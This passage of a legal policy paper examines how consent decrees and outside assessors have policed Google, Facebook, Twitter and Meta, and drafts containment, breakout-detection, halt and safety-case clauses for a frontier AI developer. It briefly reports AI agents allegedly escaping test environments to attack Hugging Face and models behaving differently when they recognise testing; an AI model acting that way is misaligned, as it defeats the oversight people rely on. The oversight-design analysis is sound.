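The FTC changed its data security orders the following year. Smith (2020), then director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. Seven orders from 2019 still required a comprehensive security program, but they added specific safeguards against the failures in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions. Each company had to present its written program to its board every year, and a senior officer had to certify to the FTC that the company was complying.

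The word "reasonable" had almost vanished from the orders' security terms, a change Smith did not mention. Milch and Bieler (2020) noted the change in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* and argued that the replacement was no clearer. The new orders listed what a program must contain "at a minimum", which left companies to guess what else the FTC might expect. If the agency demanded something that was not on the list, a court would again have to hear from two opposing experts.

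Milch and Bieler are right about the general duty, but the items on the list are much easier to enforce. If an order requires a company to encrypt Social Security numbers and it stores them unencrypted, the judge can find a violation without deciding what counts as reasonable security. An AI decree can therefore include a broad duty to run a safety program, which gives an outside reviewer something to assess, as long as the terms the government expects to enforce in court are precise enough to apply on their own. However, a list drawn from the complaint addresses the last failure and may not cover the next one.

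### Processes, results and fixed limits

Precise terms come in three main kinds, and they age differently.

| Kind of term | Example for an AI developer | What the judge must decide | When the technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process obligation | Test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release | Whether the company ran the tests | It usually still applies, but the tests may no longer measure the danger |
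| Result | Detect 90% of staged escape attempts | Whether the company reached the figure | The company can adopt better methods, but the figure may lose its meaning |
| Fixed design limit | Allow no internet access during training | Whether the model had access | The limit may become irrelevant, or block a safer design |

A company can comply with a process obligation by running a poor test and writing it up carefully. A term that requires a result avoids this, but only if both sides trust the measurement. Such trust is hard to establish in AI safety, partly because some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. A developer that detects 90% of staged escapes could still miss a real one.

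Fixed limits are the easiest terms to check. They suit dangers that are already well understood, such as a test environment with internet access. But they give the company a reason to shift to activities the limits do not cover.

### The Meta judgment as a model of exact terms

The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states over young users combines all three kinds of term. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment on August 26, the same day the parties asked her to, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It took effect the next day.

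Publicly reported totals for the payments range from about $17 billion to $18 billion. The judgment's payment schedule adds up to $16.68 billion over ten years. Two further payments, $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million to resolve older complaints about Facebook data, bring the maximum to $17.21 billion, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed. The higher reported total probably includes Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion, reported in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

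#### Time limits and age checks

By default, teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, and Meta must block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. The drafters anticipated several ways around them. A teenager's linked accounts share one allowance, and when the time runs out, Meta may not suggest switching to messaging, which the limit does not cover. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours, but Meta may not pad a short video with silence or a still image to reach that length. Meta can still promote videos that are long without padding, and the exception gives it a new reason to do so.

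The judgment also requires Meta to check the age of every user in the participating states within a year. It sets maximum rates for wrongly classifying teenagers as adults:

| Method | Deadline | Ages 16–17 | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | One year | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own system | One year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own system | Two years | 10% | 5% |

An accredited outside tester must check each method every year. Under the judgment, Meta is presumed to comply if it properly uses a certified commercial product, but not if it builds its own system.

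These are strong result terms because a judge can check compliance by comparing two numbers. But the rates exclude teenagers who trick the system. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement* (2026) also noted that nothing limits how many adults Meta may wrongly treat as teenagers. Meta could meet its targets partly by misclassifying more adults. A target for detecting dangerous AI agents would need a matching limit on false alarms, or the developer might reach it by flagging so much activity that its staff stopped reading the alerts.

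For some duties, the parties did not yet know what was achievable. Meta must build a prototype model that detects children under 13 and then set its own target for removing their accounts in the second year. The auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses it, it must explain why and describe how it plans to change the model. This approach would suit new AI safety techniques, although it puts fairly light pressure on a company, which sets its own target and only has to explain a miss.

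The states also agreed to send Meta examples of cosmetic filters that the judgment bans and of those it allows. An AI decree could likewise use examples to define "loss of control," a term whose meaning matters a great deal in California's case against OpenAI.

#### The auditor

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices jointly choose an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. The auditor has access to raw data, internal documents, systems and staff, but Meta can withhold legally privileged material. If the auditor reports a material weakness, Meta must draft a corrective plan within 30 days, then get the auditor's approval and start carrying out the plan by the 90th day. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

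The process is slow by the standards of AI development. Each report covers a year, and drafting and comments add about three months. A weakness that appeared at the start of the year could last about 18 months before Meta had to begin fixing it. The auditor can warn the states sooner, and a state can go to court immediately if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires it. A decree for a frontier AI developer would need to make such early warnings routine.

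The auditor's term also ends shortly after the fifth annual report, while most of Meta's other duties last ten years. In the later years the states will have to find breaches without the auditor's help.

Meta must let the states see the full reports, but the states must keep them confidential, and the public gets an executive summary. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification was important but the public was unlikely to see the actual data. In an AI case, some secrecy would be justified because a detailed report on a containment flaw could help attackers. The decree could still require the company to publish its test results and the number of unresolved weaknesses.

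#### Terms that depend on rivals

Some of Meta's duties become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept substantively equivalent ones, whether by agreement, under a legal requirement, or voluntarily with an auditor's certification. For the stricter duties to apply, these rivals must also accept comparable age checks and at least five years of audits, and a large new competitor would have to join too.

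If all of them do, Meta's night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and its time limits will last the full ten years instead of five. The daily limit will also change. The judgment sets it at 60 minutes for each app and 120 minutes in total, so a teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them, although the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) described the change as a drop to one hour.

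Another $5.02 billion of Meta's payments depends on the rivals accepting these duties and the larger rivals making comparable payments. If a state never meets the conditions, Meta keeps that state's share. If a state later gives a rival easier terms than Meta's, it must ease Meta's terms to match.

AI developers often object that a safety rule would slow them down while their competitors kept going, and conditional terms partly answer this. A developer might accept a longer testing period before each release if named rivals accept it too. But one rival could then block the stricter rule for everyone by refusing. The decree's unconditional duties should therefore be strong enough to deal with the danger on their own, and the state should be wary of promising a developer any easier terms it gives a competitor.

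#### Supporters and critics

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that hidden like counts, muted notifications and the option to turn off algorithmic feeds would help combat compulsive use. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, welcomed the auditor. Other child safety advocates wanted more. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said the settlement relied too heavily on parents, and Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it did not address infinite scroll.

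New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the deal weaker than what his state obtained, according to Fortune (2026). New Mexico went to trial and won an order that limits minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The settlement's default limit looks stricter on this point, although the two may count time differently.

EFF, the digital rights group, opposes the settlement because it requires age checks for everyone and more monitoring of teenagers. The Center for Democracy and Technology shares some of these concerns but supports giving families more control. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists other objections, including that legislators could not constitutionally have imposed some of the changes and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". The payments that depend on rivals give some support to the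 charge of regulatory capture, because they give the states a financial reason to seek the same rules for Meta's competitors.

The judgment defines inappropriate content by reference to Meta's own content policies, so state officials can now go to court over how Meta interprets them. EFF objects to this and fears that officials will use the power against posts about sexual health. An AI decree that made a developer's safety framework binding would create a similar problem, since developers don't write these frameworks for judges to enforce. The developer might also be able to weaken its duties by revising the framework. The drafters should attach a dated copy to the decree and identify the sentences that are precise enough to enforce.

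### A worked example: "adequate safeguards during model testing"

Suppose OpenAI offered California a promise to maintain "adequate safeguards during model testing". The clauses below, which neither side has proposed, show how a drafter could make that promise enforceable.

Enforceable terms could start from OpenAI's own practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company announced that its frontier training has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

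The drafter must first decide which models and activities to cover. OpenAI's announcement about internet access concerns training, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during tests, so the clauses should name both training and testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would be a poor source for the definition because its risk process covers externally deployed models but only some internal use. It would be better to apply the terms whenever a model uses software tools. OpenAI has already expanded its monitoring to more activity involving tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

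In this example, a covered model is any model that OpenAI trains, modifies or controls and that can run code or operate software tools, whether or not OpenAI has released it. The parties would probably also bargain over a minimum capability level to exclude small research models. Each clause has a trigger, an action, a deadline, a record and a responsible officer.

1. **Isolation.** Before OpenAI trains or tests a covered model, the head of security must confirm in a signed log that the environment has no route to the internet. In the seven days before the run, and every 30 days during it, a team that did not build the environment must try to break out and log the results.
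2. **Detection.** Each quarter, an outside team must stage 20 breakouts without warning. OpenAI must detect at least 18 of them within ten minutes, with no more than an agreed number of false alarms. The head of monitoring must send the results to the attorney general within 14 days of the quarter's end.
3. **Halt.** When a person on an agreed list orders a halt, or OpenAI detects a breakout, it must stop the model's output within 35 seconds and every program the model has started within five minutes. The system must record these times automatically, and the head of infrastructure must keep the records for five years.
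4. **Restart.** After a halt, OpenAI must not resume the run until the head of security has signed a written finding of the cause and the repaired environment has passed a new breakout test. OpenAI must send the finding to the attorney general within 72 hours of the signature.
5. **Safety case.** At least 14 days before a covered model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release, the head of safety must sign a safety case. It must list the dangerous abilities OpenAI tested for, the results, the safeguards it relies on and any reviewer's objections. OpenAI must keep it for five years.

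A hearing on most of these clauses would be much simpler than the one Tjoflat imagined. If the state alleged that a halt took four minutes, the judge could compare two recorded times. The safety case is harder to enforce. A judge can check that it exists and covers the required subjects, but a weak argument would satisfy the clause, so someone with technical expertise has to assess the argument.

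The 35-second limit is easy to enforce but would do little by itself. California alleges roughly five hostile actions a minute in the Hugging Face attack, so a 35-second delay would allow about three more. Noticing the attack allegedly took much longer. The detection clause is therefore more valuable, although OpenAI would probably resist it harder because the company could fail the test. The halt clause also covers programs the model has started, because those already running on other computers may continue after the model stops.

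The restart clause responds to how quickly OpenAI reportedly resumed testing before the attack. It sets no minimum waiting period, so a company that found and fixed the cause quickly could restart quickly.

### Testing the clauses on a new training method

Suppose that a year after signing, OpenAI adopts a method the drafters did not foresee, in which a released model keeps learning while it works for customers on the internet. The system updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, every hour, so training no longer happens at a separate time or place from customer use.

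| Clause | What happens | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | If "trains" includes every update to the weights, the clause bans the method. If it does not, the clause no longer covers how the model learns. | Define training to include every update, and allow only approved, logged connections |
| Detection | Staged breakouts assume a sealed environment, which this model does not have | Define a breakout as any use of access that OpenAI has not granted |
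| Halt | It still works, but the model keeps anything dangerous it has learned | Require OpenAI to restore the last approved version |
| Restart | The ban on resuming still works, but there is no sealed environment to retest | Test the restored model and its permissions instead |
| Safety case | The model is already on release, so nothing triggers a new case as its abilities grow | Require a new case every 30 days, or after an agreed rise in test scores |

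The safety case clause fails more dangerously than the isolation clause, because OpenAI could comply with it fully while the released model became much more capable. OpenAI will quickly ask for a change if the isolation clause bans the method, but it has no such reason to point out that the safety case clause has stopped working.

A drafter could add a sixth clause for new training methods. It would require OpenAI's head of research to notify the attorney general in writing 30 days before the company first updates a released model's weights outside a separate training run, or uses any other training method not on a list attached to the decree. OpenAI would also have to complete a new safety case before using the method on a covered model. The existing clauses would still apply until the parties agreed on new terms or a judge changed them. Requiring "equivalent precautions" instead would be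 less precise and would bring back the problem in LabMD, since experts could disagree about what was equivalent.

OpenAI would object that a 30-day wait could delay its most valuable research, and that every experiment is new in some respect. The parties could reduce the burden by exempting experiments below a set amount of computing power and by describing the listed methods fairly broadly. If the descriptions are too broad, though, OpenAI could fit almost any new method under one of them and avoid giving notice.

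## Checking compliance with outside assessors: the FTC's privacy orders

Precise terms help only if someone outside the company can find out whether it follows them. In its orders against Google, Facebook and Twitter, the FTC left most of that work to outside assessors. The company hires and pays these firms to report, usually every two years, on whether it has the program the order requires. All three companies later paid penalties over alleged violations. Reporters, a graduate student, a whistleblower and, in Twitter's case, the company itself exposed the conduct, and there is no public sign that an assessor found any of it.

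### Google: the Buzz order and the Safari cookies

In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had told Gmail users it would use their private information only for Gmail, then used it for Buzz as well. Under the resulting order, which took effect in October 2011, Google could not misrepresent how it used personal information, how much control people had over it, or whether Google followed outside privacy codes. Google also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outsider review it every two years for 20 years. When the FTC announced the settlement, it called these reviews audits.

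The violation the FTC later charged took place over several months in 2011 and 2012 and involved cookies, small files that advertisers use to track people across websites. Apple's Safari browser blocked most outside advertisers' cookies by default, and Google told Safari users that this setting had the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookie. According to the FTC, Google used an exception in Safari's rules to place a temporary cookie from DoubleClick, its advertising network. Once that cookie was in place, Safari accepted DoubleClick's other cookies, including the one Google had said Safari would block.

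Consumer Watchdog's *How Google Gets Inside Browsers* recounts that Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, spotted the tracking. The Wall Street Journal reported it in February 2012. Google said it had not expected the advertising cookies to get through and had started removing them.

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) completed its first assessment of Google on June 22, 2012, four months after the article, according to NFOIC's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions*. PwC judged that Google's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected people's information. The assessment covered the period of the Safari tracking, but its public version does not mention the episode, as Gray (2018) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*.

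PwC may have discussed Safari in a passage that the FTC redacted. But the order also made the problem easy to miss, because PwC was reviewing the privacy program required by one part of the order, and the FTC accused Google of making false statements, which a different part banned. PwC could truthfully report that Google had privacy staff, training and product reviews even if Google was misleading Safari users. A safety decree could have the same gap if the assessor only confirmed that a developer had a testing procedure and nobody checked what the developer told the government about the results.

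The FTC moved quickly once the story was public. In August 2012 Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), four commissioners defended the amount by noting that the complaint did not allege that Google earned significant revenue from the tracking or that the violation lasted long. The fifth, Thomas Rosch, dissented because the settlement let Google deny liability.

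Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, asked Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to reject the deal. It objected to the size of the penalty, to the denial, and to terms that let Google keep the information it had collected. The FTC and Google answered that the data was old and of little value, and that Google had anonymized the internet addresses. Illston approved the settlement in November, largely deferring to the FTC's judgment. In her *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, she reasoned that the new terms needed to address only the cookies because the Buzz order was still in force. So Google had to file one extra compliance report, in 2014, and the assessments continued as before.

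### Why an assessment is weaker than an audit

Gray, a former FTC lawyer whom the agency had listed as a contact for the Safari case, studied the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments and called them "woefully inadequate". People had expected more because of the word "audit". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, while an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself.

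Google and Facebook chose a method that accountants call an attestation, in which management asserts that the company has a suitable program and the accountant looks for evidence to support the assertion. An attestation is technically a kind of audit, so the FTC was not exactly wrong to call it one. But Gray argued that the method can become circular, and that it is poorly suited to privacy cases because they usually arise from problems the company overlooked, which management could not have made assertions about.

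In one of her examples, an assessor would check whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. Similarly, an assessor at an AI developer would read its containment policy, while an auditor would try to get an agent out of the sandbox.

The company also had great influence over what the assessor examined. Google's program rested on seven statements, including that it had a written privacy program, employees working on privacy, and a process for assessing risks. Gray considered them too vague or repetitive to mean much, and one security expert she quoted objected that this kind of certification lets a company set the standard it has to meet. The accountants' professional body had detailed privacy principles available, but neither company's assessment followed them. The public version of Google's first assessment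 was only 22 pages long, although the assessment covered products as different as search, email and YouTube. Gray found no sign in the public versions that either company had mapped where users' information went, which is normally a central part of a privacy audit.

A later report on Google shows in more detail how the method worked. EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022), which EY sent to Google's director of privacy legal in June 2018, covers the two years to April 2018. Google's management had written the seven criteria and chosen the corresponding controls. EY judged whether the criteria were complete by comparing them with the risks that Google's own risk assessment had identified. If Google had overlooked a risk, EY's tests would probably have missed it too.

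Besides reading policies, EY's staff asked several people about the same control, watched processes at work, inspected documents and, where appropriate, tested samples. EY said it never relied on interviews alone. These methods can show whether Google was carrying out the controls it had chosen, but they are much less likely to show that it had chosen the wrong ones.

In March 2018, near the end of the period EY reviewed, Google discovered that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed private profile information from up to 500,000 accounts to outside app developers. Google found no evidence of misuse and did not tell users. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. In its letter, EY described Google's procedure for handling privacy incidents, but the public text does not mention the bug.

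The company also pays the assessor, which gives an assessor that wants the next contract a reason to avoid conflict with the company. Professional rules on independence reduce this risk but do not remove it. Gray suggested that the FTC choose and direct the assessor while the company paid. She also wanted assessors to examine credible complaints from outside groups and the FTC to reward companies for reporting their own violations.

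The FTC already had some power to reject poor work. In 2017 it charged Upromise, a college savings service, with violating its order, partly by obtaining assessments that were too narrow. But a favorable assessment can help a company defend itself. When the FTC pursued LifeLock, an identity protection company, in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. An AI decree should therefore state that a favorable report does not prove compliance, or the developer could use a weak review to defend itself.

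### Facebook: the 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's order became final in August 2012 and was due to expire in 2032. Facebook had let people limit their posts and profile details to friends, but if a friend installed an app, Facebook could pass that information to the app's developer. Users could stop this only through a separate page of app settings, which people who did not use apps had little reason to visit. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had or how much information it gave to others. Like Google, Facebook also had to run a privacy program and hire an outside assessor every two years.

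The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook soon returned to the conduct that had led to the order. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, although the sharing continued. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but gave existing apps another year. Dozens of developers then kept their access under private arrangements, some until June 2018.

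In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used the friends' data feature to collect information through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, which gave him data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that the firm was using Facebook data. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted but did not tell the people affected. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described the operation to British and American newspapers, and the FTC confirmed within days that it was investigating Facebook.

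#### What PwC examined

PwC was Facebook's assessor too. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's page *FOIA Cases*, Cambridge Analytica collected its data during periods that Facebook's assessments covered. PwC still approved Facebook's privacy program in 2017, more than a year after the Guardian first reported on the data collection.

The FTC's staff read the assessments and questioned them. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018) show that staff complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook dealt with the companies it was buying. An associate general counsel replied for Facebook (2015) that the program consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, and that Facebook applied them to acquired companies where appropriate. PwC confirmed in its own letter that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently. It addressed the letter to Facebook, which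 it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it to the FTC.

Two years later, the FTC's staff asked for clarification on the same subject. This time Facebook could cite a control it had added in 2015 to assess the privacy risks of acquisitions. The FTC's questions may have helped prompt Facebook to add the control, but they did not uncover the problem with apps.

Much of that problem lay in how Facebook enforced its rules. The Department of Justice alleges that Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access to data. A developer only had to tick a box agreeing to Facebook's terms, so users' privacy depended on what Facebook did when a developer broke those terms. According to the complaint, Facebook's response depended partly on the developer's financial value to the company, and Facebook never told its assessor this.

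An assessor could have tested this directly by sampling developers who had broken the rules and comparing how Facebook treated those who brought in a lot of money with how it treated those who did not. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could make similar exceptions, for example by waiving safety tests for its most valuable projects. A monitor should ask for a full list of exceptions and check it against the underlying records, since a company may leave out the ones that look worst.

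Facebook also relied on its order's wording after the New York Times reported in June 2018 that phone makers had special access to users' data. The company argued that the order's exception for "service providers" covered the phone makers, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. A monitor who reviews only what the company considers covered will miss disputes like this one, so the monitor needs to know how the company interprets each important definition.

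### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, without admitting or denying the allegations. It also accepted stronger checks. The assessor must gather, sample and test evidence itself rather than rely primarily on management's assertions (FTC 2019). Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor. The assessments now also cover WhatsApp, which closes part of the gap that the FTC's staff had noticed.

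The settlement also changed who is responsible for privacy inside Facebook. A new committee of independent directors oversees the privacy program and hears from the assessor every quarter. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must separately certify to the FTC each quarter that the program complies with the order, and each year that the company complies with the order as a whole. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. When Facebook confirms that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the incident to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

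PwC lost the job of assessing Facebook's privacy program. Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) reported that FTC chairman Joe Simons told a senator the agency had "effectively removed" assessors, in Facebook's case and others, by not approving them again if their earlier work was "insufficiently rigorous". This was sensible, but it came more than a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and did not correct the earlier reports.

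#### The majority and the dissents

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Simons and his fellow Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that it was better than what the agency could realistically expect from a trial. The penalty was far larger than any before it in a privacy case, and a court might have awarded much less after years of litigation. They also doubted that a judge would have ordered changes to Facebook's board or limited Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions.

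The two Democrats wanted stronger action. Rohit Chopra argued that the violations followed from Facebook's business model, which rewards collecting as much personal data as possible for advertising, and that the settlement did not change that model. Facebook would document its privacy decisions more carefully but would still make them itself. Rebecca Slaughter would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg, and she doubted that the penalty and the new terms would deter further violations.

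Both dissenters also objected to the breadth of the release. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) resolves every claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, whether or not the FTC knew about the violation. It resolves other consumer protection claims under the FTC Act only if the agency knew about them.

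The majority had a good argument about the risks of trial, and it obtained a much better assessor. But it gave up claims for unknown violations after the assessor had gone seven years without being told about an important practice. A state settling with an AI developer after a similar monitoring failure should release only claims over incidents the developer has disclosed. It could also make the release void if the disclosure turns out to be false.

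#### What the new assessor found

A federal court entered the settlement in April 2020, and Facebook hired Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its new assessor. Protiviti's first report, in 2021, was more critical than PwC's final conclusions. Swift (2021) reported in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* that Protiviti found Facebook had made "extensive investments" and built a "logical and appropriately comprehensive" program, but that it also found "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial further work. The FTC cited the assessor's findings when it tried to tighten the order in 2023.

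The public could learn much less from the 230-page report. The FTC, with advice from the company and Protiviti, removed most of the explanation of the gaps and the number of documents reviewed. It also removed Protiviti's method for testing whether apps stayed within their permissions, the issue at the center of the Cambridge Analytica case. The company said the removals were necessary to protect confidential business information.

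That reason is hard to accept for withholding the number of documents reviewed. A decree for an AI developer could list in advance what the monitor must publish, including how many tests it ran itself and how long each serious weakness went unfixed.

### Twitter: security data used for advertising

The FTC's order against Twitter followed two break-ins in 2009. In one, an attacker used a password-guessing program to get into an administrator's account and sent a false message from President-elect Barack Obama's account. The FTC alleged that Twitter had promised to protect users' information but had not taken reasonable precautions. The order, which became final in March 2011, barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading people about the security and privacy of their information. It also required Twitter to maintain an information security program and have an outside assessor review it every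 two years for ten years.

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also let advertisers use the information to target them. More than 140 million users supplied a number or an address. Twitter disclosed this itself in October 2019 and said the use for advertising had been inadvertent. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million.

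The practice went on for more than six years, while assessors were reviewing Twitter every two years. They reviewed the security program, which is meant to keep outsiders from getting at the data, but in this case Twitter's own advertising system was using the data. As with Google, the government charged the company with violating the ban on false statements, and the assessor had not been hired to check compliance with that ban.

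The FTC's action against Facebook may have helped end Twitter's use of security phone numbers for advertising. The government's July 2019 complaint accused Facebook of the same practice, and Twitter stopped about two months later. The timing does not prove a connection, but lawyers at one company under an FTC order would naturally read a complaint against another.

The new order covers privacy as well as security. Twitter had to limit employees' access to personal data, offer ways to secure an account without a phone number, report security incidents, and obtain outside assessments for another 20 years.

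#### Peiter Zatko's allegations

In July 2020 a group that included a 17-year-old tricked Twitter employees into giving up their login details, then took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other well-known people. The attack resembled the 2009 break-ins, which the order was supposed to prevent from recurring. A few months later Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a respected security researcher known as Mudge, to lead its security. It dismissed him in January 2022.

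Zatko then filed a complaint with federal agencies, and it became public in August 2022. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, that thousands of employees had poorly controlled access to its core systems, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Zatko was in a dispute with his former employer, so his claims need checking against records. But he had seen the company's systems from the inside for more than a year, which no assessor could do.

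He told a Senate committee that the FTC was outmatched by large technology companies and let them assess their own compliance. He said Twitter's staff worried much more about the French privacy regulator than about the FTC. If he was right about the 2011 order, either several rounds of assessments failed to alert the FTC to a basic, lasting problem, or the agency failed to act on it.

### How the violations came to light

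The time it took to expose each violation varied greatly.

| Company | Conduct the government charged | When it began | Who made it public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tracking Safari users after saying it would not | 2011 | A graduate student and the Wall Street Journal, February 2012 | $22.5 million, August 2012 |
| Facebook | Sharing friends' data despite users' privacy settings | December 2012, when Facebook removed its warning | The Guardian in December 2015, then a whistleblower and newspapers in March 2018 | $5 billion, July 2019 |
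| Twitter | Using security phone numbers and email addresses for advertising | May 2013 | Twitter, October 2019 | $150 million, May 2022 |

Google's cookies were on people's own computers, so a skilled student could find them within months. Facebook's private arrangements and Twitter's advertising system were largely hidden from outsiders, and those practices lasted for years. Much of what a frontier AI developer does with unreleased models is similarly hidden. The victim of the Hugging Face attack could notice that something was wrong, but a dangerous test that stayed inside OpenAI might have had no outside witness. A safety decree therefore cannot rely on journalists and researchers as heavily as the FTC's privacy orders did. It needs a monitor with direct access and a safe way for employees to contact the monitor.

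The assessors may have raised problems in the redacted passages, and companies may have fixed those problems quietly. But Simons's letter suggests that the FTC was dissatisfied with some of the assessors' work.

### What the compliance programs may have prevented

Defenders of the orders can reply that the public hears about a privacy program's failures but rarely about the violations it prevents. Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) did so much privacy work that it would be surprising if it had prevented none. By 2018, every product that Google considered relevant to privacy needed a written privacy design and a review before launch, and hundreds of company lawyers helped with the reviews, according to EY. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019.

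In one case that became public, Twitter employees prevented a violation of the company's FTC order. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter two months earlier, told staff to give outside writers full access to its internal records. FTC chair Lina Khan later told Congress that doing so would have violated the order. The order gave experienced security employees a rule to point to, and they looked up material for the writers instead of letting them into the systems.

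A compliance program can weaken quickly. Twitter's heads of privacy, security and compliance all resigned in November 2022, during mass layoffs. An assessor who visits every two years could miss such a change for many months. A decree for an AI developer should call for an immediate review when a senior safety officer leaves or the developer makes a large cut in safety staff.

Spending and staff numbers are weak evidence that a privacy program works. Better evidence would be the number of launches that reviewers stopped or changed, or the share of planted violations they caught. None of the public assessments gives enough of this information to estimate how many violations the programs prevented. An AI developer could keep such records from the first day of a decree, at little extra cost.

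#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent events suggest that the orders still depend heavily on insiders and private lawsuits. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data in violation of the company's FTC order. Meta denied his claims and said he had left after poor performance reviews. Meta's assessments now cover WhatsApp, so the assessor's reports should help show who is right, if the FTC or a court makes the relevant parts public.

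The same month, a jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from people who had turned off a tracking setting. The Buzz order forbids Google to misrepresent how much control users have over their data, and the dispute was about that control. But private plaintiffs brought the case to trial, and the jury was not deciding whether Google had violated the order.

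NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks from product changes. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. Automation could make the reviews faster and more consistent, but it makes independent testing more important, because one error in an automated system could affect thousands of decisions. The same would apply if an AI developer used its own models to review its safety tests.

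Efforts to hold Meta's leaders personally responsible have produced little public evidence. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers for about $8 billion, alleging that they had let the company violate the 2012 order. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial, before Zuckerberg testified.

Under the states' 2026 judgment against Meta, the company needs the auditor's approval for any corrective plan. The FTC's early orders gave assessors no such authority, so a company whose assessor found a problem could largely decide for itself how to respond.

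## Checking compliance with technical experts: the Microsoft and Google antitrust cases

The FTC's assessors could confirm that a company had a privacy program without learning whether the program worked. Two antitrust judgments, against Microsoft in 2002 and Google in 2025, assigned some of the compliance checking to software experts with access to source code. Microsoft's experts worked for about eight years and found serious defects that a reader of the company's paperwork would probably have missed. But they could not settle what the decree required or make Microsoft fix the defects quickly.

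### One undefined phrase in Microsoft's first decree

In the early 1990s, many computer makers had licenses that required them to pay Microsoft for every computer they shipped, even those that ran a rival's operating system. A maker that installed a rival's system therefore paid for two systems on the same computer. In July 1994, Microsoft agreed to a consent decree with the Department of Justice that banned these licenses and several similar terms. Microsoft also agreed not to require computer makers to take another product in order to license Windows.

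Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the Microsoft decree in February 1995. He thought it was too narrow and its arrangements for checking compliance were inadequate. An appeals court reversed him that June, holding that a judge may not reject a settlement because the government could have brought a broader case. Another judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, entered the decree in August.

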